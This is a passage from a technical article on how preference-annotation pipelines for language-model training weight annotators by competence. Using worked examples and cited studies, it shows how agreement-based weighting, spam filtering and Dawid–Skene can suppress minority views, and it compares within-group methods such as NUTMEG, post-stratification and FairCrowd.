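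Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels and deletions. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, these alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.6% to 37.5%, and adding the consensus weights raised it to 38.3%. Using the consensus weights without the reliability model made almost no difference. Deleting the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about raised Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, without any estimate of competence.

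The reliability scores are less trustworthy. In MultiPref they averaged 0.65, but the very low ones belonged mainly to people who had labelled few pairs. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. The improvement on HelpSteer2 therefore cannot come from knowing who is competent, unless the positions happen to correspond to individuals. Each benchmark reports one judge's overall preference, so the results do not show whether the model became better or worse for the people whose votes RGPO overruled.

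### Reliability weights for single comparisons

A developer can also drop the annotators from the model and estimate how reliable each comparison is. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give comparison *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1. If the language model in training assigns the recorded choice a probability of *p*, the comparison's likelihood becomes

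wᵢp + (1 − wᵢ)(1 − p)

A weight *wᵢ* of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half removes the comparison's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the recorded preference. A penalty keeps *wᵢ* at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the recorded choice. An annotator with an unusual view on one topic therefore keeps her full weight on other topics, which a single reliability score per person does not allow. On that one topic, however, the method compares her choices with a model trained mostly on other people's choices.

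A single choice also gives little evidence of its own reliability. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed and correct labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true scores would misjudge whether a label had been reversed with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where *d* is the score gap. This probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 10% for a gap of 2.2. Mistakes on close comparisons are almost impossible to detect without more annotators.

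Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They measured win rates against a model trained by DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 35% as the share of reversed labels rose, while their method won 53% to 55% of the time. But their method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been reversed. A rival method that spread its corrections evenly over reversed and correct labels did equally well. The higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that either method can identify wrong labels. Random reversals also resemble careless clicks more than they resemble disagreement between groups.

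### Asking the same annotator again

Self-consistency avoids comparing annotators with each other. The developer repeats some pairs later in an annotator's work and counts how often she makes the same choice. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability *η* and otherwise flips a coin. Even when careful, she has a chance *δ*/2 of changing her answer. Her expected agreement with herself is

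½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If *δ* is 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats her choice 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time.

Comparing an annotator with an expert is much less informative when the choices are close. Suppose that each pair has one response that careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling them apart would take roughly 90 times as many checked items as with repeated pairs. On three of the four real preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check needed 100 to 500 items per annotator.

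The advantage shrinks if the annotator has only a weak preference. Someone who has a 60% chance of choosing one response, and decides afresh each time, will repeat her choice only 52% of the time, however carefully she reads. Repeating only clear-cut pairs avoids penalising her but, like easy gold questions, tests little except attention. She may also remember her first answer, which would make her look more careful than she is.

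The coin-flip assumption is also weak because careless annotators often follow habits instead of choosing at random. Someone who always picks the first response gets a perfect consistency score if the repeated pair appears in the same order, and zero if the developer swaps the responses. Someone who always picks the longer response gets a perfect score in either order.

Rewording an item can reveal annotators who respond to its wording rather than its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same annotator rated two differently worded versions of a harmful prompt on a 100-point scale, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions for overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But no consistency test can detect an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer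 means "supportive". Finding such annotators requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups answer the same items.

Self-consistency doesn't depend on other people's views, so an annotator with a rare opinion can still score perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. But the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. They may have read more carefully, but a ceiling effect could also contribute, since an annotator who rates every prompt 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent.

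## When competence weighting removes minority views

In the invented pool of 80 annotators from group A and 20 from group B, weighting by agreement removes most of B's influence, even though both groups make errors on 10% of items.

### Scoring the pool against its own majority

Suppose all 100 annotators judge every item, and the developer scores each of them against the majority's answer. On a shared item, that is almost always the answer everyone prefers. On a divisive item, it is A's answer. The weights then follow from the log-odds formula:

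1. Members of A match the majority 90% of the time on both kinds of item.
2. Members of B match it 90% of the time on shared items, but only by mistake on divisive ones, so their score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%.
3. Each member of A gets a weight of log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and each member of B gets log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32.
4. The 80 members of A have a combined weight of 176 and the 20 members of B have 6.5. B's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 3.5%.
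5. On a divisive item, B's answer has 18 votes from B, now worth 5.8, and 8 mistaken votes from A, worth 17.6. Its support falls from 26% to 12.8%.

Three-quarters of the remaining support for B's answer comes from members of A who chose it by accident. A reward model fitted to these votes puts A's answer ahead by 1.92, compared with 1.05 without weights and 2.20 on a shared item, so almost none of the disagreement is left in the training signal.

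B's weight depends on how many divisive items the dataset contains.

| Share of items that are divisive | B's match with the majority | Weight of each member of B | B's share of total weight | Support for B's answer on divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 | 17.1% | 23.7% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 14.7% | 21.8% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 3.5% | 12.8% |
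| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

When more than 50% of items are divisive, B's weight is negative. At 60%, each member of B would get a weight of −0.32, which would reverse B's votes even on shared items, where B agrees with everyone else. A developer who adds prompts on a divisive topic such as politics therefore reduces B's influence on prompts about a shared one such as cooking.

The simple version of the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates one accuracy per annotator, reaches the same weights. Starting from vote shares, it first estimates an accuracy of 77% for members of A and 62% for members of B. These estimates make the updated labels nearly certain, so the second round gives 90% and 58%. Because the algorithm treats the 100 votes as independent, it calculates odds of more than 10⁵⁸ to 1 in favour of A's answer on a typical divisive item.

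Filtering out annotators with low agreement reduces the minority's influence even more than giving them less weight. Members of A agree with the average other annotator on 77% of items, and members of B on 61%. If each person labels enough items, a developer who drops the lowest-scoring fifth of the pool will drop all of group B and nobody else. Average agreement between annotators then rises from 74% to 82%, which looks like an improvement in quality.

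### Three explanations for the same labels

A score of 58% is also what a member of A would get by reading one item in five and clicking at random on the rest. The developer can rule that out by comparing annotators with each other. Two members of B agree on 82% of items, while two such careless annotators would agree on only 51%. B's answers are therefore systematic, but three quite different situations could have produced them:

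- B holds different values, and each group reports its own preference correctly 90% of the time.
- The divisive items have correct answers, and B is mistaken about them, perhaps because of a shared misconception.
- The divisive items have correct answers, and B's members are specialists who know them while A is mistaken.

The labels are identical in all three cases, but the weights that suit them are not.

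| Explanation | Weight of each member of A | Weight of each member of B | Support for B's answer on divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 2.20 | 2.20 | 26.0% |
| B is mistaken | 2.20 | 0.32 | 12.8% |
| B are specialists | 0.32 | 2.20 | 60.4% |

Agreement-based weighting always gives the middle row. Dawid–Skene produces this result because it assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on all items, and treating 80 people as consistently accurate fits the data better than treating 20 that way. The better fit comes from the size of the groups and is not evidence about who is right.

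Suppose five annotators drawn at random judge each item. A simple majority picks B's answer on 11% of divisive items, and weighting cuts this to 4%. If B is mistaken, weighting helps by removing about two-thirds of the errors on these items, but if B's members are specialists, it removes about two-thirds of the correct labels. If the groups want different things, B's preference prevails even less often than under a simple majority.

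Real datasets probably mix all three. Members of B might be right that a phrase is a slur, but wrong about a medical fact, and they might differ from other annotators in how blunt they like a chatbot to be. No single weight per person suits all of these items.

Examples of the specialist case are easy to find in content moderation. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised annotations, points out that most annotators may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognise. If the task is to decide whether a comment contains a hateful reference, the few who spot it are correct, and their agreement with the pool is low because they know more.

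Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't settle whether the majority or the minority is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, construct two yes-or-no questions with the same votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. On both, two-thirds vote yes, yes voters are 67% sure and no voters are 83% sure. On the first question, only a sixth of people would vote yes if the answer were no, so a two-thirds vote for yes points to yes. On the second, 95% would vote yes if the answer were yes, so two-thirds is surprisingly few and points to no. Everyone in the example reasons perfectly, so carelessness and overconfidence don't explain the ambiguity.

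Their solution is to ask people to also predict how others will vote, and then pick the answer that is more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this made 21% fewer errors than a simple majority. The method could help a developer tell specialists from people with a misconception, because specialists often know that others will get the answer wrong. But it assumes that a best answer exists. If annotators predict that 15% of the pool will choose B's answer and 26% do, the method selects B's answer. Where the groups simply have different tastes, B's answer wins only because people underestimated how common B's taste is.

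Outside information can also come from checking the facts, finding out what annotators know about the subject, and asking for their reasons. Zhang and colleagues asked for a written justification for 28% of the preferences in their dataset. A written reason can show whether an annotator is making a claim that can be checked, such as "the second response gets the dose wrong", or expressing a preference, such as "the first one is too preachy".

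### When group B keeps its influence

Competence weighting does not always remove minority views. For example, the two groups' weights stay equal if the gold questions cover only shared factual items. But it is hard to know which items are shared. A developer might choose items on which the first three annotators were unanimous, but half of all random trios from this pool contain nobody from B. About 28% of the unanimous items would be divisive, nearly all with A's answer as gold. Members of B would then score 69% and members of A 89%, so each member of B would get little more than a third of the weight of a member of A.

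B also keeps most of its influence if divisive items are rare. When they make up 5% of the dataset, B still has 17% of the total weight. Divisive items may be this rare in collections of mostly factual or coding tasks, but not in a dataset gathered to capture differences in values.

Weighting works best when competence is unrelated to group. Suppose half of each group is careful and errs on 5% of items, while the other half errs on 15%. A developer who measures these error rates accurately on shared items gives the careful annotators a weight of 2.94 and the others 1.73. B keeps exactly 20% of the total weight. Support for B's answer on divisive items falls from 26% to 25%, which is closer to the 20% of the pool who hold B's view.

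If competence is correlated with group membership, even well-chosen gold questions reduce B's influence. Suppose B's members are working in a second language and err on 20% of items. Each member's weight falls to 1.39, and the group's share of the total falls to 13.6%. The lower weight reflects real mistakes and would be appropriate for answering factual questions, but it would under-represent B's preferences on everything else.

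### Dawid–Skene when expertise varies by item

B is a minority in the invented pool, but a group can also lose its influence without being outnumbered. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) compares Dawid–Skene with a simple majority in one setting that satisfies the model's assumptions and one that violates them.

When a few annotators are always right and everyone else guesses, a simple majority works only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the size of the pool. With 100 experts among 10,000 annotators, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items, and with far fewer experts it is little better than a coin toss. Dawid–Skene identifies the experts from their agreement with each other, and its error rate shrinks exponentially as their number grows. This case is the strongest theoretical argument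 for inferring competence, because equal weights ignore nearly all of the available knowledge.

In the second setting, half the annotators are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones. The other half do the reverse. With 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, the algorithm estimates accuracies of roughly 80% for the first half and 50% for the second, because it averages over all items. It therefore gives the second half almost no weight, and people who are guessing decide the rare items. With 100 annotators, the algorithm would get nearly half of the rare items wrong, while a simple majority would get about one in 2,000 wrong. The majority does better because the first half's guesses cancel out and the second half's votes still count.

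Gao and Zhou prove a weaker but general version of this. As the numbers of annotators and items grow in the right proportion, the algorithm has at least a 30% chance of making at least one error for every eight rare items. The error rate of a simple majority vote, by contrast, falls exponentially with the number of annotators.

The failure would be hard to spot from overall accuracy. In a set of 10,000 items, getting half of 100 rare ones wrong adds only half a percentage point to the error rate. But if the rare items are the ones about a minority's dialect or religion, the developer has lost most of what the specialists could contribute.

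A simple majority beats Dawid–Skene here because non-specialists guess at random, but it is not a general remedy. If non-specialists share a misconception, as A's members do in the third explanation above, both methods choose the wrong answer.

### What spam filters remove from real datasets

Some researchers exclude annotators for disagreeing with the others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, annotators judged whether each comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. The researchers excluded one candidate who passed the attention checks but whose chance-corrected agreement with the others on the second question was only 0.13. This candidate was probably paying attention, but may have misunderstood the task, had a different view of what counts as negative, or known the context better. Even the six remaining annotators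 split four to two on some comments. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets on the quality of arguments, found three datasets whose creators had removed annotators for inconsistency with their colleagues, and only five whose creators had considered demographic balance when selecting annotators.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of such filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, which researchers usually delete or lose. Of 22 datasets they considered, two were suitable:

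- DICES-350, in which 123 annotators rated the safety of the same 350 conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators had identified 19 of the annotators as spammers.
- A survey in which 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork on a seven-point scale. Its creators had identified 40 as spammers.

The researchers scored every annotator with MACE, CrowdTruth and average chance-corrected agreement. They then removed the lowest scorers one by one and compared the remaining answers with those of the genuine annotators.

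None of the methods worked well beyond the first few removals. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no cutoff classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of those removed at any cutoff were genuine annotators. On DICES-350, MACE and the agreement score did better than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and CrowdTruth soon did worse. Even a developer who knew that DICES-350 contained 19 spammers and removed the 19 lowest scorers would probably have lost at least as many genuine annotators as spammers.

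Once the researchers had removed more than about 5% of annotators, every method also made the remaining labels less representative, moving the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators. The filters generally made the answers to each item more uniform too, and CrowdTruth did so the most. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools, so the safe amount of filtering was far less than the amount of spam.

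The reason is that these methods test for the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers were indistinguishable from genuine annotators by their scores or the variety of their answers. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than genuine annotators. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three methods detected them fairly well. When they added spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and the agreement score failed on both datasets. MACE, which models such habits, caught them all on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer.

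Weighting annotators by their agreement with the majority can give a careless annotator more weight than a careful member of a minority. Suppose the majority calls 70% of responses harmless. Someone who clicks "harmless" every time without reading matches the majority on 70% of items and gets a log-odds weight of 0.85, while a careful member of B in the hypothetical pool gets 0.32.

The 5% cutoff comes from only two datasets, so it is better read as a warning than as a precise rule. The datasets' creators labeled spammers using manual checks and several kinds of evidence, and may have misclassified some people. The study measured how much variety in answers was lost, but not which demographic groups lost members. Everyone in these datasets also judged every item. Preference datasets rarely have that much overlap, so estimates of each annotator's agreement would usually be less reliable.

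An older study, Balayn and Bozzon's *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), found less damage. The researchers applied CrowdTruth to 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. They distinguish spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret comments differently from the majority. With a simple toxic-or-not label, CrowdTruth identified spammers well but could not tell the other two groups apart. The researchers accepted this because only 2.3% of workers fell into the uncertain group. CrowdTruth's scores were less trustworthy with finer scales, on which people had more ways to differ. Even after they removed the spammers, only about one worker in ten always agreed with the majority, so penalizing every disagreement would have affected nearly everyone.

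### How research treats consensus

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, review 346 papers on annotation from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They object to what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat annotators as faulty instruments measuring one true value and so mistake differences of opinion for measurement error. They also argue that standard agreement statistics encourage researchers to remove dissenting people or labels, because doing so raises a dataset's score. The invented pool shows the same incentive, since removing B raises average agreement by eight points.

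Minority views can also disappear before any weighting. Some of the work that Munir and colleagues reviewed describes annotators who fear losing pay, so they guess what the client wants instead of reporting their own judgement. If a company pays by agreement and B's members learn to give A's answer, they will score 90% and receive full weight. Support for B's answer will be 10%, all from mistakes. Reweighting cannot restore B's views, because B's members never recorded them.

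The review is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur. It covers papers in which annotation was a substantial part of the contribution and groups them by theme, but it does not estimate how many minority annotators any method removes. Its conclusion that researchers should treat disagreement as a signal does not apply to all disagreement, since some comes from people who misread the question or did not read it.

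Poor documentation makes it difficult to establish how often this happens. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers using annotators to evaluate models reported quality control significantly less often than papers creating datasets. They also found that only 34% of annotation tasks came with published guidelines and only 19% with any description of training. Without the guidelines, an outsider can't tell whether an excluded annotator broke the rules or gave an answer that the rules allowed. Nobody can repeat Fleisig and colleagues' test without the excluded annotators' labels.

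### Leaving spam in also distorts minority estimates

Not filtering annotators at all can misrepresent minorities just as badly. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the result as almost certainly wrong, because online polls of volunteers attract people who click through for the reward. When Pew Research Center asked its own panel the same question, only 3% of respondents under 30 agreed, according to the television station WPXI. If spammers always answer yes, they need to make up only about 18% of a young sample to raise the figure from 3% to 20%.

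Spammers damage the results for some groups more than others because they lie about who they are. In a 2023 comparison with reliable benchmarks, Pew Research Center found that errors in polls of volunteers were nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the whole population. Spammers may claim to belong to these groups because researchers often look for members of them, or because they answer yes to everything, including a question about Hispanic ethnicity. Giving a scarce group more weight then gives the impostors' answers more weight too. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens found a related effect in *NUTMEG* (2025), where random answers made the minority's estimated labels less accurate even though the method was given each simulated annotator's group.

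*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing spammers from a survey of 11,114 US adults. The first used four trap questions to which the honest answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used an invented social network called Fizzypress (6%). Excluding everyone who failed at least one removed 18% of the sample. The second used a commercial screening service, which flagged nearly half of respondents. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file, which removed 64%.

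Before filtering, 13% of Hispanic respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated yes-or-no questions, which almost nobody would do honestly. Filtering with the trap questions reduced that share to 2% or less in every demographic group. The screening service did about as well but excluded far more people. Matching against the voter file raised the figure for Hispanic respondents to 18%, mainly because many genuine respondents declined to give contact details.

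Trap questions do not depend on agreement with other people's opinions, so a sincere respondent with a rare view can pass them all. Mercer notes that many attention checks miss most spammers or confuse honest respondents. Still, trap questions are much more like gold questions on shared facts than like the agreement scores that remove group B.

Removal rates by group can also mislead. The trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, while the gap for the voter file was six points. A developer who judged the filters by how evenly they flagged the two groups would have chosen the voter file, even though it was the filter that made Hispanic respondents' answers less reliable.

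## Measuring competence within groups before weighting by population

A developer who wants careful annotators and a representative result might multiply each person's competence weight by their post-stratification weight. In the invented pool, this still leaves B underrepresented. Measuring competence by agreement with the pool's majority gives each member of A a weight of 2.20 and each member of B 0.32. Multiplying by the post-stratification weights of 0.875 and 1.5 changes these to 1.92 and 0.48, so the 80 members of A have a combined weight of 153.8 and the 20 members of B have 9.7. B's share of the total rises from 3.5% to 5.9%, far below its 30% share of the population, and support for its answer on divisive items is 14.7%.

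The factor of 1.5 corrects only for B's scarcity in the pool, not for the competence scores, which already give each member of B about a seventh of the weight of a member of A. Post-stratifying first doesn't help either, because A's answer still wins the reweighted vote on divisive items by 66% to 34%, so members of B still match the winning answer only 58% of the time.

### Scoring annotators against their own group

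The result changes if the developer compares each annotator with her own group:

1. Find the majority answer within each group. On divisive items, the two groups now have different reference answers.
2. Score each annotator against her group's answer. Members of A and B both match it 90% of the time, so everyone gets a weight of 2.20.
3. Rescale the weights so that each group's total equals its population share. B gets 30% of the weight, and support for its answer is 34%.

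Competence affects how weight is divided within a group, but not the group's total weight. If half of group B's members err on 5% of items and the other half on 15%, the more accurate half gets 63% of B's weight, while B's total stays at 30%.

A developer could instead keep the pool-wide scores and scale B's total weight up to 30% at the end. That works in the invented pool because all members of B have the same score. But suppose two of B's 20 members share A's views. B would still have its full 30%, but these two, the least typical members of the group, would carry 43% of it because they match the pool's majority 90% of the time. Support for B's answer within the group would fall from 82% to 56%.

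### Removing random error

The 34% is still above the true 30% because of random error. With an error rate of 10%, the same correction that works after ordinary post-stratification recovers the true figure:

(0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.30

The developer needs an error rate for this step, and the result depends on whether she measures it within groups or across the whole pool. Within either group, two annotators agree on 82% of items, which implies that each errs 10% of the time. Across the pool, annotators match the majority on 83.6% of items, which would suggest an error rate of 16.4%. Using that figure would give 26% instead of 30%, because the correction would treat some of B's real disagreement as noise and remove it.

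If the groups err at different rates, the developer has to correct each group's vote for its own error rate before combining them. Suppose B's members err on 20% of items because they are working in a second language. The population-weighted vote for B's answer is then 31%. Correcting each group separately gives 100% support in B and none in A, which combine to the right 30%. Correcting the combined vote using the average error rate of 13% gives 24%.

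*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a similar model for emotion labels. In it, each annotator usually draws an answer from the item's true label distribution but sometimes draws from a noise distribution, and the model estimates how often each annotator draws from the noise distribution. In the invented pool, erring on 10% of items is the same as flipping a coin on 20%, and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 is again 0.34.

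The correction is reliable only for averages over many votes. If none of five annotators picks an answer, the formula gives that answer −12.5% support. It also turns the 90% vote on a shared item into 100%. No finite gap in reward can fit a 100% share, so a developer who trains on corrected shares has to cap them below 100%.

### NUTMEG: a true label for each group

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to estimate competence within groups when each item has few labels. It keeps MACE's model of how annotators spam but gives each item a separate true label for each group. It assumes that an annotator who isn't spamming gives the true label for their own group. The method returns a competence score for each annotator and a label for each group on each item. The developer then decides how to combine the groups' labels.

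NUTMEG's model does not link one group's true labels to another's, so fitting it amounts to running MACE separately on each group, except that NUTMEG also fills in labels for groups with no annotator on an item. It finds other items on which the groups that did answer have the same estimated labels as on this item, and averages the missing group's estimates across those items.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and gave each annotator its own rate of random answering. The annotators labelled 500 two-answer items, with five annotations per item. They varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 100% and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with a majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other models that estimate annotators'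 reliability.

All the methods recovered the majority's labels well. As divisive items became more common, the five rivals got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG stayed accurate. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test, since a method that produces one label per item cannot be right for both groups when they disagree. The competence scores are a fairer comparison, and NUTMEG's correlated at 0.81 on average with annotators' true competence, against 0.58 for MACE. A developer using MACE on such data could mistake good annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

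However, NUTMEG needs enough labels from the minority. With five annotations per item and a 20% minority, a third of items have no minority annotator and another 41% have only one. In another simulation, Ivey and colleagues set spam at 10% and divisive items at 20%, then varied the minority's size and the number of annotations. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the minority's true label.

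| Annotations per item | Minority is 10% of pool | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 7 | 79% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of the items, so a developer who used the majority's true labels for the minority would be right 80% of the time. For a minority of 10%, NUTMEG does worse than that with seven or fewer annotations per item.

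Suppose one member of group B disagrees with a clear majority of group A, and she errs 10% of the time. If the groups differ on 40% of items, there is an 86% chance that her vote reflects B's view. If they differ on only 5%, the chance is 32%, and her vote is more likely a mistake. NUTMEG estimates the groups separately, so it does not use A's labels to judge whether a vote from B is a mistake. This is probably part of the reason it overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely differed. A model that learned how often the groups agree could do better with few labels, though it would also pull B's estimates towards A's.

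### NUTMEG on real annotations

The real data came from POPQUORN, which contains politeness and offensiveness ratings and information about the annotators. Ivey and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to two categories and dropped groups that supplied 5% or less of the annotations. They ran NUTMEG separately for age, gender, race and education, and trained a small language model to predict each group's label. They then compared the model's probabilities with the label distribution among different annotators from the same group.

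For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted significantly better than models trained on majority-vote labels, MACE's labels or every annotator's raw answers. This held for every way of dividing the annotators except by race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other.

Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which also analyzed POPQUORN, found that age and occupation notably affected offensiveness ratings and that race strongly affected politeness ratings. NUTMEG therefore showed no significant advantage in two cases where demographic differences should have helped it.

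The politeness result also has more than one possible cause. The models trained on NUTMEG's labels made a separate prediction for each group, while those trained on the majority vote and MACE made one prediction for everyone. Ivey and colleagues did not train a model on the majority vote within each group, so the result does not show how much the competence scores added.

### What within-group scoring gets wrong

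The developer has to choose the groups and may choose the wrong ones. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness data, they found annotators divided over whether friendly swearing is offensive, a matter of personal taste that the demographic groups did not capture. They suggest that NUTMEG could also use groups made by clustering annotators' answers, but they did not test this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data and the task as well as to annotators, so no grouping of annotators will account for all of it.

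Within-group scoring also treats each group as having one correct view. The two members of B who share A's opinions would match B's majority only 58% of the time, and their share of B's weight would fall from 10% to 1.6%. B had the same problem in the whole pool. Dividing the groups further would protect such people but leave fewer labels for each estimate.

Scoring annotators within their own group treats an error the whole group shares as the group's view. Suppose the divisive items are medical questions and group B's members share a misconception. Pool-wide scoring cuts support for the wrong answer to 12.8%, while scoring within groups and weighting by population raises it to 34%. Removing random error lowers that figure only to 30%, because the misconception isn't random. A developer whose dataset mixes factual items with items on which the groups may legitimately differ could check the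 factual ones against outside evidence and use within-group scores only for the others.

### Splitting the data or weighting it

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, compared ways to make an unbalanced pool give the same answer as a balanced one. Sample weighting applies post-stratification weights to the labels on each item. Data splitting aggregates each group's labels separately, then averages the results, weighted by population share. For a simple vote, the two methods give the same result, which Ueda and colleagues prove is unbiased if each group's labels are random draws from that group's true distribution.

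With Dawid–Skene, weighting the invented pool and splitting it by group give different results. Weighting leaves A's answer ahead, so the algorithm still assigns near-certainty to that answer. Splitting gives near-certainty for each group's own answer within that group, and the population-weighted average is 30% support for B's answer.

That figure is right only because everyone in each group agrees. Ordinary Dawid–Skene assumes one true answer, so it exaggerates narrow majorities. In an example from Ueda and colleagues, ten annotators with 90% accuracy vote six to four, and the algorithm gives the majority answer a probability of 98.8%. If only 60% of B's members held B's majority view, that view would have 18% support in the population, but splitting would still give it close to 30%.

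Soft Dawid–Skene replaces the single true answer in ordinary Dawid–Skene with a true distribution of labels. Each annotator draws an answer from this distribution and then reports it with her usual errors. In a simulation with 1,000 annotators and 100 items, its estimates were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for a simple vote and 41.4 for ordinary Dawid–Skene. The data came from Soft Dawid–Skene's own model, so its small lead over a simple vote is unsurprising. Votes alone are also not enough to fully separate error from diversity. A 34% vote fits annotators who make no errors and are split 34 to 66 as well as it fits annotators who err 10% of the time and are split 30 to 70. The model's prior assumptions about error rates help decide between these explanations.

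Ueda and colleagues simulated 200 annotators from one group and 400 from another, and aimed to give the two groups equal influence. A weighted simple vote was most accurate with 100 items, and Soft Dawid–Skene with data splitting was most accurate with 150 or more. A method that added a group-level error pattern to each annotator's own was little better than no adjustment.

The researchers also used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should save. The data had 18,528 labels from 1,853 people, or about ten each. Men's and women's answers did not differ noticeably, so the researchers changed some labels to create a difference and then removed half of the women's labels. The weighted simple vote recovered the balanced result best at every level of disagreement, followed by Soft Dawid–Skene and splitting. This test favours the simple vote, because the researchers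 defined the correct answer as the result of a simple vote on the balanced data, including its random errors.

Both experiments suggest that models of competence within groups need many labels per person. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. A developer with such a dataset could still measure competence within groups by repeating some pairs or using carefully chosen gold questions, or could settle for post-stratification alone.

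### FairCrowd: equal rates across items

FairCrowd, introduced by Singer and colleagues in 2026, also adjusts aggregated labels for fairness between groups, but its groups consist of the items being labeled. In one of their datasets, annotators predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the groups were Black and non-Black defendants. In another, annotators judged whether comments were toxic, and the groups were comments that did and did not mention a discriminated group. FairCrowd limits the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels, a standard known as demographic parity.

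FairCrowd starts from the probabilities produced by any aggregation method. Normally, a comment is labelled "toxic" if its probability of toxicity is above 50%. FairCrowd moves this threshold in opposite directions for the two groups, just far enough to bring the difference in rates within the limit. If necessary, it randomises the labels of comments exactly on the threshold. If the groups are equally large, the thresholds might become 60% for comments that mention a discriminated group and 40% for the rest.

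Such a tool is useful because a majority vote can amplify a bias that annotators share. If each annotator independently gives positive labels to 55% of items in one group and 45% in the other, a majority of five gives them to 59.3% and 40.7%, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 19. On the real datasets, FairCrowd's labels were generally more accurate than those from an earlier method that flips labels to reach the same limit, especially when the limit was strict.

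But annotators' own demographics don't enter the calculation. A developer could delete every label from annotators in group B and FairCrowd would still equalise the rates. A perfectly representative pool could also fail the test, because the population may judge the two groups of items differently. Even an annotator who treats identical items identically can fail it. In an example by Singer and colleagues, an annotator gives positive labels to 80% of items with some feature and 20% of items without it, whichever group the items belong to. Three-quarters of one group's items have the feature and a quarter of the other's do, so the rates are 65% and 35%. Demographic parity may be the right goal for decisions about defendants, but meeting it is not evidence that the labels represent the annotators or the public.

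### Estimating what an informed population would prefer

Political scientists have a method that combines knowledge and representation without giving informed people extra votes. They estimate "enlightened preferences", the views that a population would hold if everyone were well informed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, describe four steps:

1. Test each respondent's political knowledge and place everyone on a scale.
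2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's vote from demographics and knowledge.
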